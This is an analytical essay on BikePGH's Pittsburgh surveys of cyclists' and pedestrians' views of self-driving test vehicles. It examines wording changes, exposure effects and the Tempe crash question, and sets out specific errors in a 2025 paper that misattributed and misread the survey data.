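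Exposure could explain the rise equally well. The share of respondents who had cycled near a self-driving vehicle rose by 18 percentage points, so if such an encounter made people ten points more likely to feel safe, the overall share who felt safe would rise by 1.8 points. Analysts could separate the two explanations by comparing the two years separately for members and for the public, because the published data for both years show which respondents were members.

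The changed wording also complicates a comparison. In 2017, people rated how safe they felt "using Pittsburgh's streets with autonomous vehicles" or answered "no experience", according to field descriptions from the Western Pennsylvania Regional Data Center (WPRDC). In 2019, they rated "sharing the road" with the vehicles and could not answer "no experience". Suppose 15% of people chose that option in 2017 and the published share includes them in the total. Just under 60% of all respondents would then be about 70% of those who gave a rating, and the small rise would become a fall of nearly nine points. If the published share leaves them out, it covers mainly people who had met the vehicles, while the 2019 figure covers almost all respondents.

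The increase in exposure is uncertain for a similar reason. In 2017 BikePGH asked pedestrians whether they had "interacted" with a self-driving vehicle, and in 2019 whether they had "been near" one. Someone who watched a test car pass on the other side of the street could answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The 2017 field descriptions also match the question about cycling to "InteractPedestrian" and the question about walking to "InteractBicycle", so an analyst who relies on the field names could swap the two groups.

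Ratings of human-driven cars fell slightly between the surveys, while ratings of self-driving vehicles rose. If people had become more generous with their ratings, both should have risen. But a larger share of members in the later survey could also explain the change, if members are warier of human drivers and more hopeful about self-driving vehicles.

### The question about Elaine Herzberg

In 2019 BikePGH reminded respondents that a self-driving vehicle had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe and asked how the crash had changed their opinion of sharing the road with such vehicles. About 37% said their opinion had become more negative, 60% reported no change and nearly 3% said it had become more positive. Yet the share who felt safe was no lower than in 2017.

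These results are compatible because a person's opinion can worsen while they still feel safe. WPRDC publishes the individual answers. In the first 28 rows, from January 31 to February 2, 2019, fourteen people said the crash had made their opinion more negative, but five of them still rated their safety at 4 or 5.

The overall figures suggest that few people went from feeling safe to feeling unsafe. If a quarter of the 37% had, the total would have dropped by about nine points, and something else would have had to raise it by nearly eleven. Under the assumptions above, the changes in membership and exposure together would add only 3.5 points. This argument is rough, because the change in wording could have hidden a drop of that size.

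Many respondents blamed Uber more than the technology. One wrote that the death "didn’t change my perception of AV’s but did of Uber". Others accused the company of trying to blame the victim. BikePGH's question had no option for people whose opinion of only one company had worsened, so they could have chosen "no change" or "more negative". Some of the 37% may therefore have been reporting distrust of Uber.

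Uber also suspended its street tests after the crash, and most people's later encounters were with vehicles run by Argo AI. So someone who distrusted Uber could feel safe on a typical day because Uber's cars were no longer on the streets. This is the best explanation of why the two results are compatible, although BikePGH chose which comments to publish and didn't count how many people blamed Uber.

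Respondents had to recall what they thought before March 2018, so poor memory could have raised or lowered the 37%. In the 28 rows, people who said their opinion had worsened gave self-driving vehicles an average safety rating of 3.0, compared with 4.4 for those who reported no change. The crash may have lowered the first group's ratings, or people who had always felt unsafe may have named the crash as a reason. The question also presupposes that opinions changed, which could have encouraged people to report a change.

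*Applying Machine Learning to Explore Feelings about Sharing the Road*, by Asadi-Shekari, Saadi and Cools (2022), found that the answer to the Tempe question was one of the four best predictors of whether people approved of testing on Pittsburgh's streets. The other three were the expected effect on injuries and deaths, feeling safe near the vehicles, and opposition to a 25 mph speed limit for them. Using these four answers, a model of many decision trees classified 80% of people correctly, compared with 52% if everyone were assigned to the larger group.

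That is a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the crash changed anyone's approval. A strong supporter of testing has a reason to answer "no change" whatever they thought before. Despite its title, the study predicts approval of testing, not feelings about sharing the road. It also groups the 168 people who "somewhat approve" with the 151 who disapprove to some degree, so the four answers distinguish firm supporters from everyone else, not supporters from opponents.

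Besides the Tempe crash, respondents might have had in mind one in Pittsburgh. In January 2018 a box truck ran a red light there and hit an Argo vehicle, sending people to the hospital, according to BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicles*. The truck's driver was at fault, so the crash could have strengthened the case for replacing human drivers.

### Encounters, regulation and written answers

Several research teams have used the surveys to study the effect of encountering the vehicles. Penmetsa, Adanu and colleagues, in *Perceptions and expectations of autonomous vehicles*, analyzed the 2017 answers and found that people who had encountered the vehicles expected more safety benefits from them. Rahman, Dey and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing safety perceptions of sharing roadways with autonomous vehicles*, compared the 2017 and 2019 answers. They found that people with more exposure felt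 safer, and that the factors associated with feeling safe had similar effects in both years.

Selection is less of a problem here than in studies of robotaxi passengers, since nobody decides to have a test car pass them. But people had to notice and recognize the car to report it. Technology enthusiasts are more likely to spot the sensors on the roof than people with no interest, who may cycle past the same car and report no encounter. Enthusiasts could therefore report more encounters even if meeting the vehicles changed nobody's opinion. The agreement between the two years doesn't rule this out, because the same error could occur in both.

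The most direct test of the rating scale came from the same West Virginia University project that compared the two years. The project judged how safe people felt from their written comments, which BikePGH withholds from the public data to protect privacy, and compared these judgments with the ratings the same people gave. The two differed significantly, which the project took as evidence that the rating question measures perceptions of safety poorly.

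The two methods give different results, but this doesn't show that the rating is wrong. BikePGH asked for notable circumstances, positive experiences and negative experiences. A person who felt safe on most days would still describe the one close pass when asked for a negative experience, and a reader might conclude that this person felt unsafe. People with nothing to report may have written little or nothing.

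Some comments include details that a single rating can't capture. One respondent's opinion swung back and forth, because a self-driving vehicle might fail to identify a cyclist, but human drivers are often distracted. That person might honestly tick 3 for "neither safe nor unsafe", or 2 one week and 4 the next, and each rating would leave out the two opposing reasons behind it.

### A dataset with the wrong owner and date

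Bedekar's 2025 paper attributes the data to a Pittsburgh Department of Transportation survey of more than 1,200 people between March and June 2021. The dataset's own page, BikePGH's *Autonomous Vehicle Survey of Bicyclists and Pedestrians in Pittsburgh*, lists only two surveys, both by BikePGH, with 1,119 and 795 answers and dates from February 2017 to February 2019. Bedekar cites a copy of this page in the US government's data catalog, which also lists BikePGH as the publisher. The data were last modified in February 2021, according to the catalog, which may be the source of the paper's 2021 survey date.

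The paper's tables show that it used the 2019 survey. They contain 787 safety ratings, and 795 people answered the survey that year. They also list 26% of people as aged 25 to 34 and 21% as "extremely familiar" with the technology, the same figures BikePGH reports for 2019. The 2017 data have no field for age.

Other figures in the paper can't have come from these data. Bedekar reports that 52% of respondents were women and 46% were men, but neither survey's published fields include gender. He also says 58% of respondents were aged 25 to 44, while his table gives 48%.

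The answers came from 795 people whom a cycling group had reached mainly through its own channels, less than a year after the Tempe crash. A reader who accepts the wrong source, and believes that a city department surveyed 1,200 residents in 2021, will instead expect something close to a cross-section of the city, surveyed three years after the crash.

### What the data question asked

Bedekar reports that people who follow news about self-driving vehicles are more willing to share their trip data, and he concludes that educating the public could increase participation in data-sharing programs. The finding is based on the field "ShareTripData". According to WPRDC, the survey question for that field was whether companies should have to "share some non-personal data" with the relevant authorities. The examples given were the number of trips, pickup and drop-off locations, and miles driven.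 The 2017 version was also about a requirement for companies, but its wording included a statement that the vehicles collect a lot of data useful to city planners, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

Nobody in either survey said whether they would share their own data. At most, Bedekar's chart shows that people who follow the news are more likely to want companies to report to the authorities. A city can't use this result to predict how many residents would sign up for a data-sharing program.

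Bedekar treats a yes as a sign of confidence in the technology, but under the corrected reading, a person may answer yes because they distrust the companies and want them to report data. In the first 28 rows, one respondent gave self-driving vehicles the lowest safety rating, somewhat disapproved of the tests and answered yes to all three questions about reporting. Another gave the highest rating, approved of the tests and answered no to all three.

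*Perceptions of vulnerable roadway users on autonomous vehicle regulations* (Rahman, Dey and Ashraf, 2024) treated the answers as opinions about regulation and found a similar pattern. Support for the data requirements was strong, but people who felt safe near the vehicles or knew the technology well were less supportive of regulation. Because that result covers six regulations, it doesn't show whether distrust explains the answers to the trip-data question. Some of the link with news may also come from people who ignored the subject and ticked "not sure".

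Respondents supported reporting requirements, but they split about evenly between "yes", "no" and "not sure" on whether to limit the vehicles to 25 mph and whether to require two employees on board. Blazina (2019) reported in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette that Boerer called for both rules anyway. An advocacy group can recommend rules that its respondents don't clearly support, so its recommendations aren't evidence of what they wanted.

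### Encounters mistaken for bike lanes

Bedekar also misreads two fields in ways that affect the paper's conclusions. "SharedCyclist" and "SharedPedestrian" record whether people had met a self-driving vehicle while cycling or walking, but he reads them as questions about shared infrastructure. He therefore takes a yes to both to mean that streets provide for both cyclists and pedestrians. People who answered yes to both were the most comfortable, so he concludes that dedicated infrastructure makes people more comfortable with the vehicles.

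Read correctly, the chart shows that people who had met the vehicles both on a bike and on foot gave the highest ratings, which agrees with the other studies of exposure. The answers contain no information about infrastructure. "SharedCyclist" also doesn't measure cycling experience, although Bedekar treats it that way in a different chart. A person who had cycled every day for 30 years without noticing a test car would have answered no.

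Bike lanes may still help, since BikePGH says it has learned that self-driving vehicles, like human drivers, get around cyclists more easily where there are lanes. To get evidence from residents, a city would have to ask them about particular streets with and without lanes.

Bedekar similarly describes "ReportSafetyIncident" as if it recorded safety problems people had reported. But the question was whether companies should have to report all safety-related incidents, even when the law doesn't require a police report, so someone who had never seen an incident could answer yes.

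The analyst made these errors, so the conclusions would be wrong even if the cyclists understood every question. Reading the field descriptions would have prevented the errors, but pretesting the questionnaire couldn't have.

### A prediction error without a yardstick

Bedekar also built a regression model to predict people's safety ratings and reports a mean squared error of 1.227. This is the average of the squared differences between the actual and predicted ratings, so a typical miss is about 1.1 points on the five-point scale. To judge whether that is good, a reader needs to know how well a much simpler prediction would do. Predicting the average rating for everyone gives a mean squared error equal to the variance of the ratings, so

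share of variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance)

Bedekar doesn't report the variance, and his tables don't give enough information to calculate it. The group averages and sizes give an overall average of 3.68. If the 61.4% who felt safe are those who answered 4 or 5, the variance could still be anything from about 0.35 to 3.1.

The individual answers allow a rough estimate. In the first 28 rows, three people chose 1, one chose 2, seven chose 3, seven chose 4 and ten chose 5, which gives a variance of 1.63. The model would then explain about 25% of the variance (1 − 1.227 ÷ 1.63). But with so few people, the 95% interval for the variance runs from about 0.8 to 2.4:

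| Variance of the ratings | Share the model explains |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | none; predicting the average for everyone is better |
| 1.23 | 0% |
| 1.63 | 25% |
| 2.4 | 49% |

Even that interval is valid only if the 28 people are typical, and they may not be. Only 13 of them said yes to the trip-data question, although BikePGH reports overwhelming support among all respondents. An error of 1.227 could therefore come from a useless model or a fairly good one. Bedekar himself calls the model's predictions poor, and he may be right, but the error alone doesn't show it.

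### Familiarity, age and car ownership

Bedekar's group averages are more useful than the model, because they rest on questions he read correctly. Combining his figures for people with and without a car gives these averages by familiarity with the technology:

| Familiarity | People | Average safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely familiar | 162 | 4.02 |
| Mostly familiar | 254 | 3.87 |
| Somewhat familiar | 303 | 3.52 |
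| Not familiar at all | 68 | 2.84 |

The gap of 1.2 points between the top and bottom groups is far too large to be due to chance. Among those who answered, people who say they know the technology well feel safer near it. Bedekar takes this as a reason to educate the public, but people who like the technology are also more likely to read about it. The answers measure how much people think they know, and in J.D. Power's 2022 survey, people who claimed more knowledge were less likely to define the vehicles correctly. If the variance in ratings is 1.63, familiarity explains only about 7% of it.

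The evidence for his conclusion that younger people feel safer is much weaker. The average falls from 4.09 at ages 18–24 to 3.49 at ages 55–64, but rises to 3.65 at ages 65 and over. The youngest group has only 33 people. Age explains only about 1.1% of the variance, and even in random samples, differences this large between the six adult age groups would arise by chance about one time in ten.

People in households with a car gave an average rating of 3.71, compared with 3.32 for those without one. The survey was poorly suited to measuring this difference because 94% of respondents had a car in the household. Only 44 people were in the group without one, so the margin of error is about as large as the gap.

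Bedekar's list of limitations is sensible, but he could have reduced some of them. He warns that certain groups may be underrepresented but doesn't mention how BikePGH recruited people, which is the main reason to expect this. He calls the study a snapshot in time, although the same page offers the 2017 answers for comparison. He also lists previous accidents as a factor missing from his analysis, but the file he used contains every respondent's answer about Tempe.
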